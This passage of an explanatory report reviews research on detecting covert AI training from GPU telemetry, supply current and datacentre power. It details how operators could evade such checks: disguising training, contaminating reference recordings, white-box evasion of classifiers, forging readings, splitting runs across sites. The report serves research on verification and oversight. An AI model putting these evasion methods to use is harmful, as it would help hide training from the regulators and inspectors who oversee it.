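Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces. Of these, 680 came from 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each update. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip.

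The classifier is a two-stage random forest, like the one for telemetry. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal divides among frequency bands, and none depends on the absolute size of the current. It sorted traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Labeling every trace as training would have been 55% accurate.

The inference in these recordings consisted only of prefill. This is a demanding test because prefill looks so much like training, but a commercial service also spends much of its time decoding, and the classifier had no examples of that. Every training trace also contained at least one complete optimizer update, which would not always be true of a very large run. If 16,000 H100s trained a 400-billion-parameter model on batches of 16 million tokens at 40% of the chips' peak rate, each batch would take about six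 seconds, so some five-second windows would contain no update. A verifier could record for longer, but nobody has tested the classifier on such a run.

### Four disguises

The researchers then disguised training in four ways and recorded 170 traces of each. They split the optimizer update into small pieces with inference in between, throttled the training, diluted it with decoy inference, or diluted LoRA training with decoy inference. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

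| Disguise | Detected without examples of any disguise | Detected after training on the other three disguises | Detected after training on all four, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

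The ranges are 95% intervals reflecting variation in results among the seventeen models. The middle column is closest to the situation of a verifier facing an unfamiliar disguise. Even there, the classifier had trained on honest traces of every model in the test, and a verifier could not obtain such traces for a secret model.

Diluted LoRA escapes detection because the update takes up only about 1% of the recording, or 50 milliseconds, and the classifier's features describe the five seconds as a whole. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a "rescue rule" that searches for the update itself. It uses an envelope with slices of half a millisecond and computes

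dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope) / (median of the envelope)

A perfectly even signal has a dip depth of 0, and one that falls silent for 20 milliseconds has a dip depth of 1. The median in the diluted LoRA traces was about 0.68. A chip that briefly goes idle also produces a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to lie below 10 kHz. Optimizer updates meet this condition, whereas high-frequency noise dominates when the chip is idle. If the classifier has labeled a trace as inference but the dip meets both the depth and frequency conditions, the rule changes the label to training.

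Gargiulo and Kulp set the required dip depth at the lowest threshold at which the rule relabeled none of their 420 honest traces without training. This gave thresholds from 0.32 to 0.47, depending on the version of the classifier. Because the thresholds were chosen this way, the rule could not add false alarms on those traces, so the lack of them is no evidence that the rule is safe. For a fairer test, they set the threshold with part of the honest traces and counted false alarms on the rest. The rule did add some, and the thresholds were slightly lower, at 0.31 to 0.43. The threshold depends on the deepest dip in the honest recordings, which total only 35 minutes, and a longer recording is likely to contain a deeper dip. The distance to 0.68 leaves some room, but a verifier would need to know what dips occur in months of ordinary service.

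The rule's 98% is also weaker evidence than the 99% for the other disguises, because the researchers designed the rule with diluted LoRA in mind. They did not test combinations, such as diluted LoRA with a split update, which might make the dip too short or shallow for the rule to detect.

### Comparing the current with declared work

A classifier needs examples of training and, ideally, of disguised training, and it has to work on chips and programs that weren't in those examples. An alternative is Scher and Thiergart's idea of giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector reads the code once to confirm that the chips are running approved inference, and records their power draw at the same time. After that, the inspector watches only the power draw and asks to review the code again if the draw departs from the recording. To escape detection, hidden training would have to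 match the power draw of one particular declared job, which is harder than merely looking unlike training. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably fool an ordinary classifier just by training about 20% more slowly.

Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using the same type of probe and another H200 recording, 23.4 hours long. The declared work was prefill and decoding with a 168-million-parameter language model, plus idle time. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of this work alone. An isolation forest repeatedly splits its data at random, and a five-second window that ends up alone after few splits gets a high anomaly score. Kimpson used separate recordings to set the threshold at the score that 95% of declared windows stayed below. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of five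 consecutive windows cross this threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, although it had no examples of training to learn from. These windows included five kinds of disguise: alternating training with inference, running both at once as separate processes, varying the timing of training steps, padding them, and capping the chip's power. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. These detections include 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already active. All 188 episodes alternated training with inference, so the test day did not cover the other four disguises.

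A classifier that Kimpson trained on the same GPU also found all 188 episodes. Two classifiers that Kimpson built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces did much worse on the new recordings. The version trained without disguises missed every window of one hidden run, in which training and inference shared the chip freely. The version trained with disguises caught that run but classified all declared prefill as training. Kimpson's reconstruction reached 91% accuracy on the original data, compared with 97% for the original classifier, so the test may be somewhat unfair to the original. Still, an operator would have good reason to reject a classifier that always flags honest prefill as training.

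The comparison with declared work can raise an alarm for any undeclared computing, not just training. Undeclared computing other than training kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, and its scores overlapped with those of hidden training. The scores also don't show whether a model was actually trained, because runs that computed every update and then discarded it looked the same as real training runs. Kimpson compares the alarms to anomalies in nuclear safeguards, which lead to questions for the operator but do not establish a violation.

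### When the reference recording is wrong

The verifier builds the reference by recording declared work while the operator controls the chip. The model learns what declared work looks like from one part of the reference, the fitting set. The other part, the threshold set, determines how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious.

If the inspectors leave a declared workload out of both parts, the monitor will be useless, but they will soon notice. With only decoding in the reference, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time.

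The dangerous mistake, which can happen without anyone cheating, is to omit a workload from the fitting set but include it in the threshold set. Kimpson fitted the model to decoding alone but set the threshold using both decoding and idle time. Idle time was very unlike the decoding data, so it scored high and raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. Like the monitor that worked, it raised no alarms during declared decoding.

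A cheating operator can run some training during the reference recording. The threshold set consisted of 340 windows, or 28 minutes, and the threshold is the score that 95% of them stay below. If slightly more than 5% of the windows contain training, the threshold can rise to the level of training scores. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training, detection of the best-hidden run fell from 100% to zero. With the threshold at 99%, which should produce fewer false alarms, four windows were enough. A verifier who raises the threshold to spare honest operators therefore makes the check easier to corrupt. Contaminating the fitting set also weakened the monitor. After Kimpson added about four minutes of training to 57 minutes of declared work, the monitor no longer flagged any windows of a new full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged LoRA. In all these cases, contamination reduced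 alarms on declared work, so the operator's records would look cleaner than before.

The verifier can check for such failures by running a positive control, a job known to be training that should trigger the alarm. When idle time had raised the threshold, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, so a single control would have exposed the problem. But when the data used to set the threshold included 90 seconds of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of openly run training while missing all of the best-hidden run. Ordinary training differs so much from declared work that it stays above even a raised threshold, so using it as a control would not reveal this failure. A useful control has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training does, and the verifier may not know how close that is.

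It would help more if inspectors witnessed the recording, but only if they can be sure that no training takes place during it. Kimpson points out that nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they compare a warhead with a template, because someone must first show that the template is authentic. One session is also not enough, since references of about four minutes from a single day flagged 29% of decoding on other days.

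Even with a good reference, the margin was thin. The alarm threshold was 0.629, and the best-hidden run never scored below 0.658. Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp let an operator adjust the disguises to the detector, so nobody knows how much effort it would take to close that gap. Kimpson's recordings did not include diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise in the earlier study. Both studies used one type of chip and models far smaller than those at the frontier. A model with 168 million parameters needs less than 3 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer data, which leaves plenty of room on an H200 for a second process. An operator serving a large model might not have that room, but would also have far more kinds of honest work to declare and record.

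### False alarms across 100,000 chips

On the test day, Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour, or three every second. Because this estimate rests on a single alarm, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 600 to 54,000 an hour.

The one alarm also occurred while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The test day included no prefill and less than half an hour of declared inference, all of it decoding, which caused no alarms. After so short a test, the true rate during decoding could still be as high as 6.3 alarms per chip per hour, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips. A verifier would need about 30,000 chip-hours of honest inference without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that a hall of this size would produce at most ten alarms an hour. A group of 1,000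 chips could supply that in 30 hours, but it is far more than one instrumented GPU can deliver.

The verifier could also look for simultaneous alarms, which would expose a large hidden run if false alarms were independent across chips. At Kimpson's rate, with each false alarm lasting ten seconds, about 31 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, so a hidden run on 1,000 chips would be obvious. But false alarms are not independent, because a new version of the serving software or a sudden change in users' requests could make thousands of chips doing declared work depart from the reference together.

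### Measuring a whole rack or site

Putting a probe on every GPU would mean installing and guarding 100,000 of them. A meter on the cable that feeds a rack or a whole building would be much easier to secure, but it might take only ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the probe. The power supplies between the meter and the chips also smooth out fast changes. The meter therefore misses the brief dip in power at each optimizer update and the frequency patterns that the classifiers rely on. It also measures only the combined power draw of everything on the cable.

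Adding up the power of many chips smooths out the fluctuations from independent inference jobs but not those from a synchronous training run. If 1,000 servers answer users' requests independently and the power of each fluctuates by 10%, most of the ups and downs cancel out, and the total fluctuates by only about 0.3%. In a synchronous training run, all the chips compute at the same time and then wait together for one another's gradients. If each chip's power drops by 30% while it waits, the total for the run also drops by 30%. A large training run can therefore remain visible from outside the building even when individual inference jobs do not.

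The overall level of power is a much poorer guide, especially where different workloads share the same chips. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, modeled such a site using records of 98,000 batch jobs from an MIT computing center and 44 million requests to language models in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Inference had priority, and queued batch jobs, which the model treats as training, filled the capacity that inference left idle. The site's total power varied less with a mixture of the two than with either alone. A verifier who expected training to appear as long stretches of unusually high power would find little evidence of it. Rises and falls over 15 minutes remained large, though. The study did not cover changes within seconds, where the training cycle would appear.

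Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that cycle in simulated power readings from a data center. A run that completes about one batch per second adds a regular rhythm of about 1 Hz. Real runs don't keep perfect time, because slow chips, heat and congested cables stretch some of their cycles, so the frequency wanders. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a wandering frequency. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, calculated how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz was in every frame, and searched for the path through the frames with the highest score

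V = (1/n) × [sum of L(j) − sum of |k(j) − k(j−1)|]

Here n is the number of frames, k(j) is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame j, and L(j) is the logarithm of how far that frequency stands out from the typical level in its frame. A path's score rises when it follows a strong rhythm and falls by one point for each 0.0625 Hz step it shifts. Inference noise has no slowly drifting rhythm, so its best path scores low.

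With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, however much the frequency of the rhythm varied. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when its frequency varied by 0.4 Hz. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second almost completely cancels out a one-second cycle, and it reduced detection to 32%. Many existing meters presumably don't meet this requirement.

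One meter per site also produces far fewer false alarms than one probe per chip. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's five-minute windows into a single decision and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run. Of the eight ways of disguising training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per batch seriously impaired the method. At its strongest, this variation hid training in up to 73% of windows, but a day of observation still exposed 87% of the runs.

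All of these figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference without site readings to check it against. The large run usually accounted for 90% of the AI chips' peak power. Detection also held when the researchers cut this share to 20%, but they gave the freed power to smaller training jobs, which have their own rhythms, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a run surrounded mostly by inference. Very large runs may also be too slow for the method to detect. At six seconds per batch, the 400-billion-parameter run described above would have a rhythm of 0.17 Hz, which is below the range the method searches. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

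Batteries could completely erase the rhythm in a data center's power draw by charging while the chips idle and discharging while they compute. Data centers may install them for an innocent reason, to protect the grid from rapid swings. The verifier would then have to place the meter between the batteries and the chips, or measure the batteries' charging cycle.

Some legitimate work also has a regular rhythm. In simulations, a more elaborate detector classified inference requests that arrived in regular waves as training at least 97% of the time. Small training jobs that a site had permission to run would also set off the alarm, and the meter could not show which job was responsible or how large it was. Total energy would not show the job's size either. As *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* explains, the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied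 and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

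## How could an operator disguise training, and what would it cost?

An operator who wants to train in secret can undermine any of four assumptions that a verifier makes: that training looks like training, that the readings are genuine, that the whole run takes place at one site, and that the operator has declared all its work. Each method needs a different defense, and several of the defenses need hardware or cooperation that doesn't exist yet. Disguise also takes extra time or money, which some operators can spare much more easily than others.

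### Making training look like something else

The disguises in the telemetry and current-probe studies are all designed to make this assumption false. A verifier can train the classifier on known disguises and compare the chip's behavior with the declared work. Both help, but a disguise nobody anticipated may still go undetected.

A cloud provider could instead ignore the pattern and measure quantities that are harder to hide. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that masking only adds activity, because the operator can't remove the computation that training needs. They propose comparing each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the data rate between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. If developers must report runs above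 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for a single job, to also flag pieces of a larger run.

The argument works for total operations but is weaker for the other two quantities, since an operator can train more slowly or choose a method that communicates less. The thresholds also don't separate training from inference, because 1,000 H100s at peak speed perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days, whatever they are running. Seferis and Fist accept the resulting false alarms because they expect few companies to be able to afford frontier training. A regulator can use their test to decide whom to inspect, but inspectors still have to find out what the chips did.

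### Forging the readings

An operator who can falsify telemetry does not need to disguise the training itself. A data-center owner could invent readings, replay old ones, or install a version of the monitor that labels everything as inference.

Rahman and Tajdari list a safeguard against each. A protected read path would keep the operator's software from changing values between the sensor and the monitor. A key in the hardware would sign the readings with a fresh random number from the verifier (a nonce), so the operator could not answer a new request with an old recording. Secure boot, which checks software before it starts, would cover the monitoring program and the classifier's weights.

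These safeguards work only if the verifier trusts whoever makes the chip and its keys. A domestic regulator may, but a rival state probably won't. A signature also proves only what the sensor reported, so an owner who altered the circuit in front of the sensor could get a valid signature on a false value.

A probe owned by the verifier doesn't rely on the chip's software or keys, but the verifier needs access to the building. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously and protect the probe's readout from tampering. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes even more physical security for an agreement between rival states, including records of who touches which device and random inspections of the equipment. Tamper-evident seals and signing keys are only extra layers of security in that design.

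Layered monitoring helps because forged telemetry would have to match the readings from the probe and the building's power meter. Cankaya warns that an operator could rehearse an attack in secret on a copy of the equipment. But the operator would still have to defeat every layer at once, on every attempt. Switching off a monitor would not be enough, because the verifier would notice the missing output.

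### Splitting a run among sites and providers

A developer can also cut a large run into pieces that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. The developer can train for a while with one cloud provider and then move the partly trained weights to another, or train with several providers at once and exchange updates between them.

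As a countermeasure, Seferis and Fist propose that providers compare records, directly or through a central body. For each customer, this body would add up the computation used by jobs that ran one after another and by parallel jobs that exchanged a lot of data. It would flag the customer if the total or the average speed was too high. They would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model would take at least three years to train. For a run of 10^26 operations, that limit is about 10^18 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 1,000 H100s. Many large inference services would also exceed this limit.

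The scheme assumes that only a few providers can host frontier training (Seferis and Fist say fewer than ten), that they know who their customers are, and that they share what they know. Providers already record job durations, network traffic and energy use for their own purposes. Sharing is harder, because providers in the United States, Europe and China would all have to join. The central body calculates its sums per customer, so front companies that pass the identity checks would also defeat the scheme. Seferis and Fist support it by reasoning through scenarios, not with an experiment.

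They acknowledge that it would fail if training ran in parallel with almost no communication. The experiments they cite trained models of up to a billion parameters this way on four servers. The technique has since advanced. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points to Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters trained over the internet. It was trained with a variant of DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Rahman estimates that, with compression, each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, which an average US home connection can carry.

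Rahman then simulated runs across sites that each had no more computing power than 16 H100s, the limit for unregistered clusters in the strictest proposal he found. The simulated operator could reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, with 34 sites and $31 million of hardware. Reaching 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53, took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

Those totals overstate what the operator would gain. Small sites can't hold large models, so the operator has to train models that are far too small for the computation spent on them. Rahman estimates that the two models would be only as good as models from ordinary runs of 6.4 × 10^24 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations that were suitably sized for their computation. The prices are also for about two years of training, and finishing in six months would take at least four times the hardware. The simulation extrapolates from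 experiments with at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion parameters, so its results for thousands of sites are very uncertain.

Seferis and Fist think regular exchanges of data would reveal a split training run, while Rahman thinks an operator could make the traffic irregular and that monitoring it would be nearly useless. They are considering different settings. A cloud provider could reasonably ask why a supposed text service sends a steady 40 megabits per second, or 432 GB a day, but nobody can ask that about an unregistered site in a rented warehouse.

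To catch training on unregistered clusters, the verifier has to find the chips. Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a memory limit for such clusters. The memory limit would force the operator to use more sites and raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half. More sites also need more staff, any of whom might talk. But Rahman rates none of these measures as highly effective against a state. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that distributing training makes it harder to detect and shut down, though it considers export controls still relevant.

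### Leaving work out of the declaration

An operator can describe most jobs truthfully and omit one. Checking the declared jobs more carefully won't reveal the omitted one. Cankaya proposes letting a group of chips communicate with the outside only through a tapped cable and requiring the operator to explain nearly all the data that leaves. The verifier picks random pieces of the recorded traffic, and trusted hardware repeats the computation that supposedly produced them.

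This assumes that the chips have no hidden way to send data out, such as a radio signal, and that the operator's work is repeatable. It also covers only chips the verifier knows about. An operator might instead declare the run but invent its history, and the verifier would then have to check the stored training transcript.

### The price of delay

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much their disguises slowed training on four models, compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. If a disguise reduces training speed by a fraction s, a 100-day run takes 100 / (1 − s) days on the same chips.

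| Disguise | Loss of training speed | Length of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Split update | 28.1–55.8% | 139–226 days |
| Throttling | 39.1–41.7% | 164–172 days |
| Dilution | 48.1–56.2% | 193–228 days |
| Diluted LoRA | 33.8–69.3% | 151–326 days |

To disguise training and still finish in 100 days, an operator with 10,000 chips would need between 13,900 and 32,600 chips. The upper figures come from diluted LoRA, which can't train a frontier model from scratch. Disguised full training would take 139 to 228 days on the original 10,000 chips, and the current probe caught nearly all of those disguises.

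The overhead for frontier developers might be lower than these figures suggest. Splitting the update reduced speed by 56% on the smallest model but only 28% on the largest, although four models are too few to establish a trend. The measurements also count the added inference as waste, but an operator with millions of users could mix training with inference that customers pay for.

How much delay an operator can tolerate depends on how fast everyone else is moving. Rahman uses a model by the research organization Epoch AI, in which the longest sensible training run lasts

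T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. A longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. At current growth of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 times per year, the limit is about 4.5 months (137 days). Even the disguise with the smallest overhead in the table would extend a 100-day run slightly past that.

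Rahman assumes that under a treaty that slowed AI development, yearly growth would be 6%, 50% and 3%, which raises the limit to 740 days. An operator could then accept even the 326-day run, so such a treaty would make disguise more practical for anyone who breaks it.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguise is uneconomical at frontier scale. That is plausible for a company racing its competitors, but a state or a group with a military or ideological aim may be willing to wait or to buy more chips. Seferis and Fist would consider a verification scheme effective if it stretched training to three years or more. For a 100-day run to take that long, the disguise would have to reduce training speed by 91%.

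A longer run gives a verifier more time to discover it. If a verifier had an independent 1% chance of discovering a run each day, the chance of discovery would be 63% over 100 days and 96% over 326 days. Buying more chips shortens the run but leaves more evidence, in the form of purchases, buildings and employees.

### When the operator knows the detector

Rahman and Tajdari treat an evader who knows how the classifier works as a "disaster scenario", which assumes that regulators can normally keep this secret. A domestic regulator might manage that, as tax authorities do with some of their audit criteria. Between rival states, secrecy probably couldn't last, because the monitored state would want to inspect the classifier before allowing it into its data centers, to check that it neither leaks secrets nor produces baseless accusations. The evader would then receive the classifier as a condition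 of the agreement, without any need for infiltration, and white-box evasion would be the normal case.

One proposal is to make the methods public and keep the sampling schedule secret. Cryptographers have long followed a similar rule, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Both states would know what the verifier measures and how it analyzes the results, but only the verifier would know which chips it will check and when. The verifier could give the operator a hash of the schedule in advance and reveal the schedule itself afterward, so the operator could confirm the verifier had followed it.

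If the measurement schedule is secret, the operator can't disguise training only during measurements. A secret schedule would also have stopped one of the white-box tactics that Rahman and Tajdari tried, which exploited the boundaries between the classifier's time windows. It would do little against another, which was to run a copy of the classifier and pause training whenever the estimated probability of training rose too high, because at almost any moment the chip would not appear to be training. The tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether further rounds of retraining would make a classifier resistant to white-box evasion, and how much speed the evader would lose.

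Cankaya suggests keeping evidence so that verifiers can re-examine it with newer software. The operator would then have to evade detectors that don't exist yet. Telemetry would take little storage. Nine four-byte readings per second from each of 100,000 chips come to about 114 TB a year. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught every disguise once it had been trained on examples, so stored readings might well expose an old run, though by then the operator would have the trained model.

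### Deterring a covert adversary

A verifier doesn't have to make cheating impossible if the operator is afraid of getting caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) developed this idea for cryptographic protocols in which several parties compute something together without revealing their inputs. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that everyone follows the protocol and at most tries to learn extra information, or that a cheater will do anything. A covert adversary is between these two, and cheats only if the cheating can stay hidden. Shavit models the operator as a covert adversary.

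Aumann and Lindell measure a protocol's strength by a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If a strategy gives the cheater probability p of success, the honest parties catch the cheater with probability at least ε × p. The protocol does not rule out successful cheating, but it can be much more efficient than one that does.

Cankaya applies the model to AI agreements. Cheating is deterred when

d × L > G

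where d is the chance of detection, L is what the cheater loses if caught, and G is the expected gain. With a gain worth $1 billion and a 30% chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $3.3 billion. SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million for violations, so even with certain detection, the fine alone would not deter a developer who expected to gain more than that. Lost customers and contracts might. For a state that expects a decisive military advantage, there may be no large enough penalty.

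Deterrence also depends on what the cheater keeps after being caught. In the strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing. Deterrence then requires d × L > (1 − d) × G, so at a 50% chance of detection the loss only has to exceed the gain. If the cheater kept the gain even when caught, the loss would have to exceed twice the gain. Stopping a hidden training run halfway comes close to the strictest version, but an operator caught after the run ends still has the weights, which are easy to copy and hide.

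### Telling a fault from a violation

Deterrence also requires the verifier to show that an anomaly was a violation. When a recomputed output doesn't match the record, the cause may be cheating, a random bit flip in memory or a bug in the verifier's software. If the operator can plausibly blame a malfunction, the deterrent weakens. For example, if a verifier noticed 96% of violations but could prove only one in ten of those, the operator would face a 9.6% chance of punishment for each violation.

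Hardware failures give operators of large data centers plenty of innocent explanations for an alarm. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. Not all of them would set off an alarm, but an operator who wanted to use a failure as an excuse would rarely have to wait long for one.

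Treating every anomaly as cheating would be no better, since false accusations would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. He recommends testing the system before deployment to learn which false alarms it produces and why. The parties would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. He does not specify these steps, partly because the question is political.

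The operator has reason to suspect faults too, because a verifier could design its device to leak information through failures, one bit at a time. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded. A similar limit on unexplained anomalies would restrict how much an operator could blame on malfunctions, though cheating below the limit would still pass as ordinary failure.

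## Does the distinction hold when training consists largely of inference?

The disguises described so far hide a backward pass. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model produces much of its own training material, and most of the chips in a run may never perform a backward pass. The operator has no backward pass to disguise on those chips, and a sensor that reports inference is correct, even though the chips are helping to train a model.

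### One step of reinforcement learning

A step begins with a batch of tasks, such as math problems or programming exercises. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt is called a rollout. If the task involves tools, the rollout also includes the model's commands and the results they return. A program or another model then scores the rollouts, for instance by checking the final answer or running the code. The training software uses the scores to change the weights so that successful attempts become more likely, then sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts for the next step.

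In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version of the method, an attempt counts for or against a behavior only in comparison with other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score for the task) / (standard deviation of those scores + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, although generating it took as much compute as any other. Developers therefore have good reason to discard many of their rollouts.

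*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements of how long each phase of a step takes when the phases run one after another. In earlier studies, generation took about 70% and 85% of the step, and over 90% when the outputs were long. In the paper's own test, generation took 49% of the time over the first 60 steps, and 58% with longer chains of reasoning. The share also depends on the model, the tasks and how long scoring takes. The higher figures come from systems that trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the share may be different in the largest runs at frontier companies.

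### Generation's share of the computation

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes 6N. If the developer trains on a fraction f of the tokens it generates, and scoring costs little, then

generation's share = 2N / (2N + 6fN) = 1 / (1 + 3f)

Generation takes 25% of the computation if a developer trains once on every generated token, and about 73% if the developer trains on only one rollout in eight.

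Generation can take an even larger share of chip time, because decoding leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s, a decoding pass takes 42 milliseconds of chip time, and training takes about 1 millisecond per token. If 15 rollouts share each pass, each generated token takes 2.8 milliseconds. Generation therefore takes up nearly three-quarters of the chip time if the developer trains on every rollout, and more than 95% if it trains on only one in eight. Rollouts also differ in length, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the slowest one.

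To reduce this waiting, many systems generate rollouts on one set of chips and compute updates on another. LlamaRL, one of the systems that Gholipour and colleagues reviewed, trained models of up to 405 billion parameters on 1,024 H100s, using rollouts generated by weights one version behind the newest. Another system, ROSE, generates rollouts on idle GPUs borrowed from a service that answers users. A chip may therefore switch between answering users and generating rollouts from one minute to the next, running the same software for both.

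This matters for the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built to tell whether a given GPU is training. The correct answer is no for every chip in the generating set. Their closest tests mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference, but the chips in those tests also computed the updates. Their list of ordinary kinds of training doesn't include reinforcement learning.

### Inference that ends before training begins

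In reinforcement learning, the update usually follows the rollouts within minutes or hours. The gap can be much longer when a developer uses one model to write training text for another. This text is called synthetic data. Epoch AI puts the cost of generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25% of that model's pre-training compute budget, which it considers an extreme case. (Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.)

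Distillation also trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs may be text or the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A verifier who looked only at the student's run would see that 3% and miss the compute used to train the teacher.

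One data center could generate text in March and another could train on it in September. No measurement in March could show that the work was for training, because generating text for training differs from generating it for other uses only in what someone does with the files later. The operator may not have decided yet how to use the text. Customer conversations can also become training data later, if the company keeps them and its terms allow it.

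Legal definitions of training compute also differ. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, whereas the 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, did not. A verifier who enforced the EU definition by looking for backward passes would miss that compute.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how a developer could repeat the process. A model gives better answers when it has extra time to reason. The developer trains a new model to produce those better answers immediately, then gives the new model extra time to reason and repeats the cycle. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, playing 25,000 games against itself before each round of training and 29 million in all. The final network played at a professional level even without searching ahead. Ord thought it unclear whether this would work for language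 models and had seen no company succeed with it. But he pointed out that outsiders might not notice if one did, because the AI Act requires oversight only once a developer places the model on the EU market.

### How much of the training the outputs carry

Developers normally discard rollouts after using them to update the model. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept them to find out how much of a run they could reconstruct from the text. They first repeated the original reinforcement-learning updates on the stored rollouts. The model trained this way improved briefly and then collapsed, because small differences from the original model grew with each update.

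They then tried a simpler method, training the same base model to imitate every stored rollout, right or wrong, without using the scores. One update per batch, in the original order, reproduced the whole learning curve of a 1.7-billion-parameter model over 1,000 steps. The average gap on four benchmarks was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. The order mattered. When they fed in the batches backward, the imitating model approached the final math score within 100 updates and then fell back to about where it had started.

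Most of what the copy needed was in the rollouts from the end of the run. On a set of logic puzzles, the base model was 71.9 percentage points behind the trained one. Training repeatedly on the last batch alone, which made up 0.1% of the rollouts, cut the gap to 0.9 points. SmolLM2, a smaller model from a different family, needed more of the rollouts. Its gap on school math problems was 5.2 points with the last batch and 0.9 with the last 50. The rollouts also improved a different, smaller model, which suggests that someone who has them doesn't need the original weights.

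The last batch of the math run held 4,096 rollouts. If each were 2,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token, the batch would take up 33 MB, about 1% of the size of the model's weights. A verifier could therefore make sure that no weights left a building and still miss that most of what the training achieved had left as text.

The finding does not show that an operator can avoid updates. The last batch was valuable because the model that wrote it had already been through 999 updates, which some chips had to compute. Sheng and colleagues also worked only with models of up to 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check.

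### 95% under inspection and 5% hidden

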